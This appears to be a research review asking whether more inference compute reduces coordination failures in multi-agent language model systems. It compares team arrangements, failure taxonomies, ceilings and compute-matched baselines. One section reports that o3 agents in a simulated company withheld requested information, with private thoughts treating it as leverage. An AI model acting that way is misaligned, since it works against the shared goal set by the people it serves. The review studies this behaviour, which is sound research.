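# Does added compute reduce coordination failures in multi-agent language model systems?

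## What is a coordination failure, and what counts as added compute?

A multi-agent language model system consists of two or more agents that work on one task and exchange information or feed their outputs into a common result. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads its context, reasons, and acts by sending messages or using tools such as a file editor or a web search. Developers build such systems to write software, search the web and analyse company filings, often because several agents can work at the same time. These systems fail in two broad ways. An agent may be too weak for its part of the work, or every agent may be strong enough but the parts still do not fit together. Developers can pay for more computation while the models run, but it is an open question whether this makes the parts fit together more often.

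### A program that breaks only after the merge

Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give a small example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. A service reads and writes prices directly in a database. Agent A adds a cache, a temporary store of prices that the service has already looked up. A also changes the existing function for updating a single price so that it deletes the outdated copy from the cache. Agent B, which cannot see A's edits, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing them straight to the database.

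Each patch (a set of edits to the code) works when tested alone, and the version-control program merges the two without reporting a conflict. Suppose a customer then looks up item x, and the service returns a price of 100 and caches it. A bulk update lowers the price in the database to 80, but the next lookup still returns 100. A's patch introduced a rule that every price change must clear the cached copy, and B's function doesn't clear it. This is a coordination failure, which is a joint failure of agents who could each do their part, and which arises because their actions, beliefs or information do not fit together. In this case, B lacked information about A's rule.

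The same wrong price can come about in other ways. Suppose B receives A's finished patch, with the new rule in plain view, and writes straight to the database anyway. B then has all the information and help it needs, and the shortfall that remains is a capability gap. Or suppose B asks whether anything besides the database stores prices, and A, which has just built the cache, does not reply. That is a cooperation failure, a coordination failure in which an agent withholds help that it could give. In yet another version both agents know about the cache and answer each other's questions, but A's code relies on every writer to clear the cache while B's code relies on cached prices to expire after a minute. Either design would work if both agents followed it, so the fault lies in incompatible assumptions. (A published taxonomy of fourteen multi-agent failure modes, which Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais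 (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, summarise, draws finer distinctions.)

Experiments have produced all of these. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten agents different pieces of information and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece to another. OpenAI's o3 model reached 17% of the achievable output, but 95% when software answered every request automatically, so most of the shortfall came from agents not sending information that others had requested. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested incompatible assumptions by having two agents on the same model write different methods of one class. The experimenter told one agent to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, to imitate the habits of different developers. When the agents had only bare method signatures, the merged classes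 passed 25% of their tests, against 56% for a single agent that could also see how the class stored its data. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) gives a similar example in which one agent converts an invoice field from dollars to whole cents while another computes totals from the old field. The two files merge without conflicts, but the resulting program is broken.

Xia and colleagues ran agents on 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a Python web framework, and found one case of interference in 834 runs. Interference occurred in 97% of runs on tasks they built to provoke it, using real Django code. They suggest that review had already made the historical changes compatible, and they warn that the 97% does not estimate how common such failures are in ordinary work.

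Researchers use the word "coordination" differently. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. Under that definition, poor coordination is itself a capability gap. The two can still be distinguished if "capability" refers only to an agent's own part of the task. An agent that writes sound code but never reads its messages has no capability gap in this narrower sense, although its team may well fail.

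### Agents, harnesses and five arrangements

Every agent runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes control over where the system stores its state, how it recovers from errors and when it stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) adds permissions, which determine whether an action runs automatically, needs approval or is prohibited. In the pricing example, a harness could refuse any merge that fails a test which reads a price, runs a bulk update and reads the price again. Someone has to think of that test, but the harness can then refuse the merge without further reasoning from a model.

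*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five common arrangements across six sets of tasks. In the table, *k* is the maximum number of steps per agent, *n* the number of agents, *r* the number of orchestrator rounds, *d* the number of peer discussion rounds, and *p* the number of extra peer rounds in the hybrid. The last column gives the measured overhead relative to a single agent.

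| Arrangement | How information moves | Model calls grow as | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One loop, one memory, no messages | *k* | 0% |
| Independent agents | Each works alone; a last step joins the outputs | *nk* | 58% |
| Orchestrator | One agent assigns work and combines or checks results | *rnk + r* | 285% |
| Peer to peer | Every agent can write to every other | *dnk* | 263% |
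| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct messages between workers | *rnk + r + p* | 515% |

Agents A and B worked as independent agents. A single agent with both jobs would have had the cache in its context when it wrote the bulk update. An orchestrator could have scheduled the cache first and told B the new rule, and peers could have told each other about it. These arrangements change where the relevant information is when an agent needs it, but none guarantees a correct program, since the single agent may forget its own rule and the orchestrator may leave it out of the instructions.

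### Four ways to add compute

Inference compute is the computation used to run models rather than train them. Researchers usually measure it in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), model calls or money. A team of agents can use more of it through longer reasoning by each agent, more independent samples, more rounds of messages, or more agents.

Longer reasoning usually means a higher reasoning effort, a setting or token limit that controls how long a model reasons before it answers or acts. With more reasoning, B might notice that the service already has a function for updating one price and write the bulk update as repeated calls to it. After the merge, A's version of that function would clear the cache on every call, and the customer would see 80. B could choose this design without knowing that the cache exists. But B cannot learn what A wrote by reasoning alone, and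 this design would also have failed if A had renamed the function.

Drawing more samples means that B writes the patch several times from scratch. Suppose three patches out of ten reuse the existing function, so at least one working combination exists. B's own tests cannot identify it, because all ten patches pass them. Choosing the most common solution, as self-consistency does with answers to a question, would not help either, because the most common solution here is the faulty one. Extra samples repair this failure only when combined with a check on the merged program.

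More rounds of messages would let A announce the rule. Xia and colleagues measured how much an ideal announcement helps. In artificial tasks, a scripted change altered up to four functions that the agent's code depended on, and an accurate message of about 130 tokens cut the average number of newly failing tests from 2.50 to 0.04. In tasks using real Django code, the message rescued 89 of 108 runs. The researchers generated these messages from a template after the other change was complete, whereas agents in the middle of their work have to realise that a detail matters to another agent and mention it before that agent finishes.

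Another agent could review the merged code or take over all the code that writes prices. But each additional agent that edits the pricing code could also break A's rule, which would make coordination worse.

Adding rounds and adding agents both multiply the number of model calls, but they do not cost the same. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the token cost of a discussion in which *K* agents answer over *T* rounds and read one another's latest messages from the second round on. If a prompt has *c* tokens and an answer has *l*, the total is

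*KT(c + l) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)l*.

If prompts and answers are 500 tokens each, two agents use 5,000 tokens over two rounds. Doubling the rounds raises the total to 11,000. Doubling the agents instead raises it to 14,000, because each new agent reads all the other agents' answers and adds an answer that they all read.

*PACE* also offers a way to tell when extra agents form a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checks whether any model call reads the output of another line of work. If none does, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the results, the "agents" are only additional samples. An improvement from five agents that never read each other's output is therefore evidence about sampling.

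A compute-matched comparison therefore has to name the resource it holds equal. *PACE* lists six candidates: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. It compares them one at a time and never adds them up. Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of steps. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, report tokens weighted by approximate price, counting each output token as five fresh input tokens.

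Switching to a stronger model differs from all four because it changes what an agent can do with a given number of tokens. If an experiment upgrades the model and lengthens its reasoning at the same time, researchers cannot tell which change produced the result. Measuring compute in money can hide this problem, since a stronger model often costs more per token and the upgrade then looks like added compute. Kim and colleagues avoided this confusion by varying the model and the arrangement separately. More capable models also do not always work better together. In the information-sharing experiment of Yadav and colleagues, the smaller o3-mini reached 50% of the achievable output, compared with 17% for o3. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and group output was 0.16, though eight models are too few to establish that no relation exists.

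### Failures per what?

The choice of denominator for a failure rate can reverse the conclusion. In a hypothetical example, a software team grows from two agents to six. A handoff is any point where one agent's work depends on another's, and each failed feature comes from exactly one failed handoff.

| | Two agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Features attempted | 20 | 60 |
| Features that work after merging | 16 | 36 |
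| Working features per agent | 8 | 6 |
| Failures per feature attempted | 20% | 40% |
| Handoffs | 10 | 120 |
| Failures per handoff | 40% | 20% |
| Tokens used | 4 million | 30 million |
| Failures per million tokens | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Working features per million tokens | 4.0 | 1.2 |

Total output more than doubles while output per agent falls by a quarter. A manager who needs features quickly may be content with that. Coordination has improved when measured by failures per handoff, but has become twice as bad when measured by failures per feature. Failures per token is the least trustworthy measure in the table because a team can lower it simply by using more tokens, a defect that working features per token does not have.

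Published results also depend on which measure is used. Muku simulated agents that all rewrite one file and found *n* − 1 conflicts among *n* agents. From two agents to 32, conflicts per agent rise from 0.5 to 0.97, while conflicts per pair of agents fall from 1 to about 0.06. Yadav and colleagues found that o3 answered 60% of requests truthfully and GPT-5-mini 45%. However, GPT-5-mini submitted 95% of the tasks for which it already held all the pieces, compared with 45% for o3, and its group finished more than twice as many tasks. Kim and colleagues report two measures of how much teams multiply errors. Teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as large a share of tasks as a single agent, but an estimate based on the extra work that coordination failures cause gave a factor of about 4 to 17.

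The failure rate per task is the most informative measure of how compute affects coordination, because a user receives a merged program and has little use for halves that work only separately. Failure rates per agent and per handoff help locate the fault. Token counts belong in a separate column, as a measure of the compute used.

### What would count as yes, and what as no

The question is whether, with the model, the tasks and the agents' starting information unchanged, more inference compute lowers the share of tasks that fail even though each agent could do its part.

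A single agent given the whole task provides a baseline. Mediratta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of programming requests whose edits to the same code conflict unless someone reconciles them. A single agent with both requests satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, satisfied both in 16% of cases and used 1.17 times as many tokens.

Suppose that a higher reasoning effort raised the single agent to 70% and the pair to 24%. Both would have gained eight points, leaving the gap unchanged. The agents would be better at programming but not at fitting their work together, so the answer would be no. If the single agent moved to 64% and the pair to 40%, the answer would be yes, provided that the number of merged programs that fail even though both halves pass also fell. This condition is needed because the gap can also narrow when the single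 agent is close to 100% and has little room to improve. If adding agents raised total output but the share of failed tasks stayed the same or grew, the answer would again be no.

*PACE* gives a rule for judging whether communication between agents caused an improvement. A team shows a gain from communication over a particular baseline only if it beats agents or samples that did not communicate and that used at least as much of the stated resource. If a baseline does at least as well as the team while using no more of the resource, the rule excludes such a gain. If the team beats only a baseline that used less, the result is undetermined, because the extra resource use might have produced the same improvement without any messages.

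## How can a coordination failure be told apart from a capability gap?

A failed run does not show whether the agents could have done their parts. In the pricing example, B's faulty bulk update looks the same in the merged code whether B did not know about the cache or read A's rule and misapplied it. Researchers use three methods to tell such cases apart, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

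| Method | What researchers do | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts | Read failed runs and mark each kind of error | Which errors occur, and how often |
| Comparing with a ceiling | Give one agent all the information, or run a scripted perfect policy | How much performance the team loses |
| Automating one side | Let software do all the asking or all the answering | Which half of an exchange limits the team |

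### Labelling failed transcripts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 failure modes in three categories, and several later studies reuse these labels. To develop them, six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems. They began without a list of expected errors and stopped when they found nothing new in further transcripts.

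Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts independently, five at a time, and rewrote the definitions after each round to settle their disagreements. In the final rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two systems not used to develop the labels, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79.

The full collection has 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, which failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Labelling that many by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model applied the labels. When tested against human annotators, it reached a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the labels the humans gave, and about one in six of its own labels had no human counterpart. The percentages below add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs.

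| Category | Failure modes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32.4% |
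| Checking the result | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

The largest entry in the middle row is for agents that reason one way and act another, which can also happen to an agent working alone. The row therefore doesn't measure the share of failures that are coordination failures. Without that entry, the category falls to 19%.

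Labels also describe behaviour without establishing its cause. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information may mean that one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost part of the context. In the pricing example, B never asked whether prices were stored anywhere besides the database. An annotator might mark this as a failure to ask for clarification, even though B had no sign that it needed to ask.

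Some of the labelled errors don't make a run fail. In ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, agents repeated steps in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. In MetaGPT, a similar system, agents disobeyed the task specification in 33% of successful runs and only 17% of failed ones. Agents withheld information only in failed runs, and in about 5% of those. That 5% may be a single run per system, since humans had judged the outcomes of only 30 runs for each.

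Newer models show larger differences between failed and successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same labels and reports incorrect checking in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect checking could cause the failures, but hard tasks might also produce both poor checks and wrong answers.

The labels depend on who applies them and on the systems they describe. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judge models received the same responses and correct answers but disagreed about the detailed reasons for failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a separate taxonomy for agents that each keep a private context. It has no counterpart for three of the 14 modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations), and it includes failures that none of the 14 covers, such as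 an agent's useful ability that no other agent discovers.

A transcript is more informative when it shows the order of events. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed discussions and found that many errors appeared only after agents first read one another's answers. If an agent gives the right answer and then abandons it after reading the others' answers, it was able to find the right one at least once. Khatua and colleagues sort failed programming runs by visible symptom and then look for underlying causes: poor communication, broken commitments, or wrong expectations about the partner. These causes are interpretations of a transcript, because nobody reran the task with the supposed cause removed.

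### Will better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not remove all 14 failure modes, because even skilled people fail in a badly designed organisation. To support this, they changed the organisation while keeping the model fixed. ChatDev originally completed 25% of 32 programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34%, and letting the agents revise until a chief technology officer agent approved the result raised it to 41%, which are gains of three and five tasks over the original. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the redesign raised accuracy only from 89.6% to 91.5%. On mathematics problems, a new division of roles helped GPT-4o by about 4.6 points but gave GPT-4 no statistically significant gain.

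These experiments show that organisation matters, but the conjecture is about what happens when the model improves. Cemri and colleagues address this more directly in the same paper by comparing two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. They ran each model 100 times in ChatDev and 100 times in MetaGPT. The first row below shows the totals for the six misalignment modes combined.

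| Labels per 100 runs | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misalignment between agents | 279 | 34 | 139 | 32 |
| Repeating steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Stopping too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

The stronger model had far fewer misalignment labels in both systems. In ChatDev it still almost always repeated steps and failed to recognise when to stop, while in MetaGPT it did both much less often. The evidence therefore supports only a weaker claim than the conjecture: better models may remove most of what annotators call misalignment, while some failures persist until someone changes how the system is organised. Both models are also old, and the comparison did not test giving one model more inference compute.

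### Comparing a team with a ceiling

A ceiling is an estimate of what the team could have achieved without coordination problems. One way to find it is to give a single agent the whole task and all the information. Testing each part separately isn't enough, because an agent may manage every part and still fail to combine them. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a travel-planning test in which GPT-4 often satisfied individual constraints but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. If two agents had failed to produce those plans together, coordination would have been the wrong explanation.

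Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, apply this idea to 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent can usually solve. They split each puzzle into two views, neither of which is sufficient alone, and measure

*loss = score of one agent with both views − score of two copies with one view each*.

If a model scores 0.95 alone and 0.70 in a pair, the loss is 0.25. Each score averages 50 runs. The single agent gets one chance to revise its answer because a pair can reconsider several times during a conversation.

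Among 11 models, the weakest lost roughly half their solo performance when they worked in pairs, and the loss shrank as capability rose. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35 on average, while two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93. Since no score can exceed 1, GPT-5 lost at most 0.07 on average. Losses were largest on spatial puzzles, where agents must agree on how to describe positions, and smallest on puzzles where the solution is an assignment that satisfies a list of constraints.

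A loss measured this way mixes two difficulties. The pair has to communicate, but it also has to combine two incomplete views, which may be hard even for one agent. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separate these difficulties with a third condition. They tested 32 models on small mazes of 6 by 6 cells:

1. One agent sees the complete maze.
2. One agent sees two copies of the maze, each with about half of the cells hidden, which together show everything.
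3. Two copies of the model each see one of the incomplete mazes and must agree on every move.

A drop in performance from the first condition to the second measures how hard it is to combine the maps, and a further drop in the third measures how hard it is to work with a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse in the second condition, and nearly all did worse as a pair than alone.

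The transcripts contain clear examples of agents holding incompatible beliefs. In one, two Grok 3 agents exchanged coordinates such as (1,2), but one gave the row first and the other read the first number as the column. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mismatch. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, opened by defining its notation, stating the starting position and asking for the missing cells.

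A ceiling shows how large the loss is but not what causes it. Sun and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the conversations: making only claims that one of the two views supports, asking the partner for specific facts, explicitly combining both views, and recomputing a proposed answer before accepting it. All four were more common in successful runs. Adding an instruction for each behaviour to the prompt recovered 38% of the loss (± 14 percentage points).

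They conclude that the pairs did not fail for lack of reasoning, because a simple change of prompt could not have repaired a reasoning failure. But part of the gain may have come from additional reasoning by each agent, because one of the four instructions was to recompute answers. Without it, the other three recovered only 10% of the loss. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this extra reasoning from that of better coordination.

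All of these pairs also consist of two copies of one model, which may share habits that independently developed agents do not.

### Automating one side of an exchange

Yadav and colleagues use a different ceiling, the output of a scripted policy, and then replace parts of the team's behaviour with software. Their environment is a simulated company in which ten agents, all running the same model, work for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with different pieces of information from a set of 100, such as a department's budget or a region's sales. Every agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. An agent that submits a completed task earns $10,000 and receives a new task.

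On its turn, an agent may ask for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as many times as it likes. A public directory lists which agent holds which pieces. An agent keeps a copy of whatever it sends but gains nothing by helping, because the revenue goes to the agent that submits the task.

The best policy is a simple one in which each agent asks for everything it lacks, sends everything that others ask for, and submits as soon as it can. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so a pair of tasks takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore complete 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A scripted version averaged 204 because pieces spread as the agents share them, so a new task sometimes needs fewer requests.

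Yadav and colleagues ran three conditions, five times each. At baseline, the agents handled everything themselves. In the auto-request condition, software requested every missing piece from every listed holder, and the agents decided whether to answer and when to submit. In the auto-fulfil condition, the agents decided what to request and when to submit, and software answered every request truthfully. The figures are percentages of the 204-task ceiling.

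| Model | Baseline | Auto-fulfil | Auto-request |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |

In the auto-request condition, where software made all the requests, o3's output did not rise. This supports the researchers' view that its agents were not sending what others needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the ceiling in the same condition, so its agents answered and submitted well. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in every condition and reached only 14.4% even when every request was answered, which points to a capability gap.

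### Does automation change the behaviour it measures?

The o3-mini results do not fit this reading. The o3-mini agents answered 94.6% of requests at baseline, so they should have completed more tasks when software requested every missing piece. Instead, their output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% of the ceiling. The automated requests must have changed how the agents behaved.

The share of requests that o3-mini answered fell to 76.5%. The share of ready tasks that it submitted, those for which it already held all four pieces, fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. An agent that fails to submit a ready task isn't withholding anything from other agents. Multiplying the published averages suggests that the total number of messages nearly doubled, so the agents may have lost track of their own work among the requests.

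The agents' written reasoning gives little sign that o3-mini was refusing to help. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private thoughts for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting oneself first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's thoughts but only 0.1% of o3-mini's. These phrases were rare even though the o3-mini runs in this analysis averaged 27 tasks, far below the model's baseline of 103.

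The 94.6% response rate is uncertain. In the same paper, a comparison of run lengths gives a rate of 70.5% for what appear to be the same 20-round o3-mini runs, with identical output. Responses were probably counted differently for the two figures. The fall in completed tasks does not depend on either figure.

The inference is stronger for o3, because automating requests barely changed its behaviour. It answered 62% of requests with automation, compared with 60% at baseline, and submitted 43% of its ready tasks, compared with 45%. Many of its thoughts described information as something to bargain with. But auto-fulfil both gave every agent what it asked for and removed the need to answer anyone. The share of ready tasks that o3 submitted rose to 100%. So the 94.9% shows that o3 can do its part when it has no requests to handle, but not whether it could do the same while also serving nine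 colleagues.

Some agents may also have withheld information because they misunderstood the rules. In one thought, o3 wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But agents keep the information they send. The prompt told them to "transfer" information, which a model could take to mean giving it up. A clearer prompt might be enough to fix this kind of withholding.

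An experiment could separate reluctance from overload by placing one model agent among nine scripted agents that ask and answer perfectly. The model agent would receive everything it needed but still have to deal with incoming requests. If it submitted its own tasks promptly and left the requests unanswered, overload would be a less likely explanation.

### Capability and newer models

Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between capability and group output, measuring capability by Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. With eight models, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could still be strong.

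All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. The closest evidence on newer models is the puzzle study by Sun and colleagues, which includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and finds that stronger models lose less. It does not replicate the company simulation, because it has no automated conditions and uses pairs instead of groups of ten. The incentives also differ, because two agents solving one puzzle succeed or fail together, while an agent in the simulated company earns nothing from a colleague's task.

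That difference may explain why o3's behavior varied so much between two experiments. In the mazes of Davidson and colleagues, where both agents needed the same route, o3 volunteered information in its first message. In the simulated company, it often withheld information. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation, but it suggests that a model that cooperates in one setting may not cooperate in another.

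### Changing the instructions, the payoffs and the view

If the diagnosis is right, a remedy aimed at one kind of failure should help the models that fail in that way. Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, they gave agents an explicit protocol, which was to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. The second was a sharing bonus that paid the sender $1,000 per piece, or 10% of the value of a task. The third limited visibility by hiding the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. The table shows the number of tasks completed, out of about 204.

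| Model | Baseline | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

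The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. A bonus for helping does not teach a model how to help, so this is good evidence that o3 could have shared more without the bonus. But its response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. Much of the improvement came with better handling of its own tasks, which the bonus did not reward.

Other results fit the diagnosis less well. GPT-5-mini reached 95.3% of the ceiling with automatic answers, which suggested that it was limited by cooperation, but the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. A protocol that instructs agents to send may make up for unwillingness as well as for the lack of a procedure, so success with it does not show which was the problem. Limited visibility more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell 15% under the same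 condition, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Limited visibility hides three things at once, so neither result shows which of them mattered.

### More rounds and more agents

Longer runs give agents more turns and use more compute, but they also raise the maximum achievable output. In runs of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, o3 achieved 15%, 17% and 25% of the scripted policy's output, though the last figure is uncertain by about eight points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 77% to 79% and then 83%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 10% to 6% and then 4%. If slow starts had caused o3's low output, its percentage should have risen much more by 30 rounds.

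Yadav and colleagues then doubled the group from 10 agents to 20. They report that total output mostly rose while pipeline efficiency, the share of ready tasks that agents submit, fell sharply. The published efficiency figures are not comparable between the two group sizes, because every 20-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the larger group's nominal capacity. The last column of the table divides completed tasks by nominal capacity for both groups, using 200 for 10 agents and 400 for 20.

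| Model | Tasks, 10 → 20 agents | Published pipeline efficiency | Share of nominal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 → 73 | 45% → 18% | 17% → 18% |
| o3-mini | 103 → 187 | 95% → 47% | 51% → 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 → 121 | 95% → 30% | 38% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 → 82 | 90% → 20% | 42% → 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 → 27 | 11% → 7% | 6% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 → 108 | 68% → 27% | 31% → 27% |
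| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 → 204 | 90% → 51% | 66% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 → 293 | 100% → 73% | 81% → 73% |

Most of the collapse disappears when performance is measured per agent. Six models completed fewer tasks per agent in the larger group, but four of those lost only four to eight points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 15 points. DeepSeek-R1's output per agent fell by half, although its results varied widely between runs. The two weakest teams, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, did slightly better per agent in the larger group.

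The published response rates do not help explain the changes. For all eight models and the scripted policy, the rate with 20 agents is 0.85 times the rate with 10, which suggests that one set of rates was rescaled from the other rather than measured separately. The 20-agent runs also repeat only the baseline condition, in which neither requests nor answers are automated, so they cannot show whether agents in the larger groups withheld more information or had more trouble keeping up with their own tasks.

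## Do team gains come from coordination or from extra compute?

When Yadav and colleagues doubled their simulated company from 10 agents to 20, they also doubled the number of turns the models took. Total output mostly rose, but the extra computation might have raised it regardless of how well the agents coordinated.

Most reports that a team beat a single agent also leave it unclear whether coordination or extra compute produced the gain. In a debate, for example, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. Five agents that each answer three times make 15 model calls. If researchers compare the result with one call to the same model, the team could win because of the extra calls, even if the messages didn't help.

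### What a vote achieves without messages

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers, uses extra compute without any communication, so it is a useful baseline for a team.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and each answer is independent. A majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three answers and 68.3% with five. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over five answers lowers its accuracy to 31.7%. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any single wrong answer.

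Real samples from one model are not independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If *K* samples have an average correlation of *ρ* in whether they are correct, their average is about as noisy as that of

*K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)*

independent samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a correlation of 0.49 among 16 answers from a small model, which makes them worth about two independent ones by this formula. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes, but it explains why the benefit of further samples shrinks quickly.

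### Which baseline can settle the question?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi developed the *PACE* framework to separate these effects. Researchers first label each of the six resources listed earlier, from reasoning tokens to tool calls, as held equal, approximately matched, measured but allowed to differ, or not reported. The framework then sorts baselines into four categories.

| Baseline | What the team competes against | What a win for the team shows |
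|---|---|---|
| A: single pass | One call to the model | The whole system beats one call, for whatever reason |
| B: sampled | Several independent answers and a vote, with costs not verified as equal | The team beats that many samples, but may have used more compute |
| C: matched | A single agent with an equal budget or cap for a named resource | The team does better under that limit, though other resources may differ |
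| D: frontier | Baseline accuracy measured at many budgets and read off at the team's cost | The team beats that baseline at about the same cost |

Under the rule from the first section, comparing a team with a baseline that used less compute can rule out a gain from communication but cannot support one.

To express the confound as an equation, let *f* be the best accuracy that agents could reach without communicating, given the team's budget. Then

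*team − single pass = (f − single pass) + (team − f)*.

The first bracket is the effect of compute and the second is the effect of coordination. The equation is always true because *f* cancels out, so it does not by itself establish what caused a gain. Researchers cannot measure *f* directly because it covers every possible way of spending the budget, so they substitute the best baseline they have run.

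Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, provide suitable numbers. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions. In the debate, five agents each gave an initial answer and revised it twice. In the vote, the researchers simply took the most common of the five initial answers. Averaged over both models and all seven tests, accuracy was 0.670 for a single run, 0.747 for the vote and 0.715 for the debate. With rounding left until after the subtraction, the equation becomes

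*+0.045 = +0.076 − 0.031*.

The debate scored 4.5 points higher than the single run, but the vote scored 7.6 points higher with a third of the debate's calls. The messages and revisions therefore made the average result worse. A vote with the debate's full budget might have scored higher still, so the coordination effect is at most −3.1 points.

About two thirds of the average gap between voting and debate comes from a single arithmetic test, on which Qwen reached 99% by voting and 76% by debating. Without that test, debate trails by only about one point. Debate beat voting in 6 of the 14 combinations of model and test, but those six results are undetermined under the *PACE* rule because debate used more compute than voting.

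### Why reading other answers may add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight and adds one to it each time it reads that answer. Suppose an agent gives weight 3 to the right answer and 2 to a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its weights become 6 and 4 and it still answers correctly 60% of the time.

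Individual agents change their minds during the debate, some for the better and some for the worse, but their expected accuracy is a martingale, meaning that it stays the same after every round. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents did stay roughly flat. The agents also become more alike as they read the same answers, so a vote after the debate combines less independent evidence than a vote before it.

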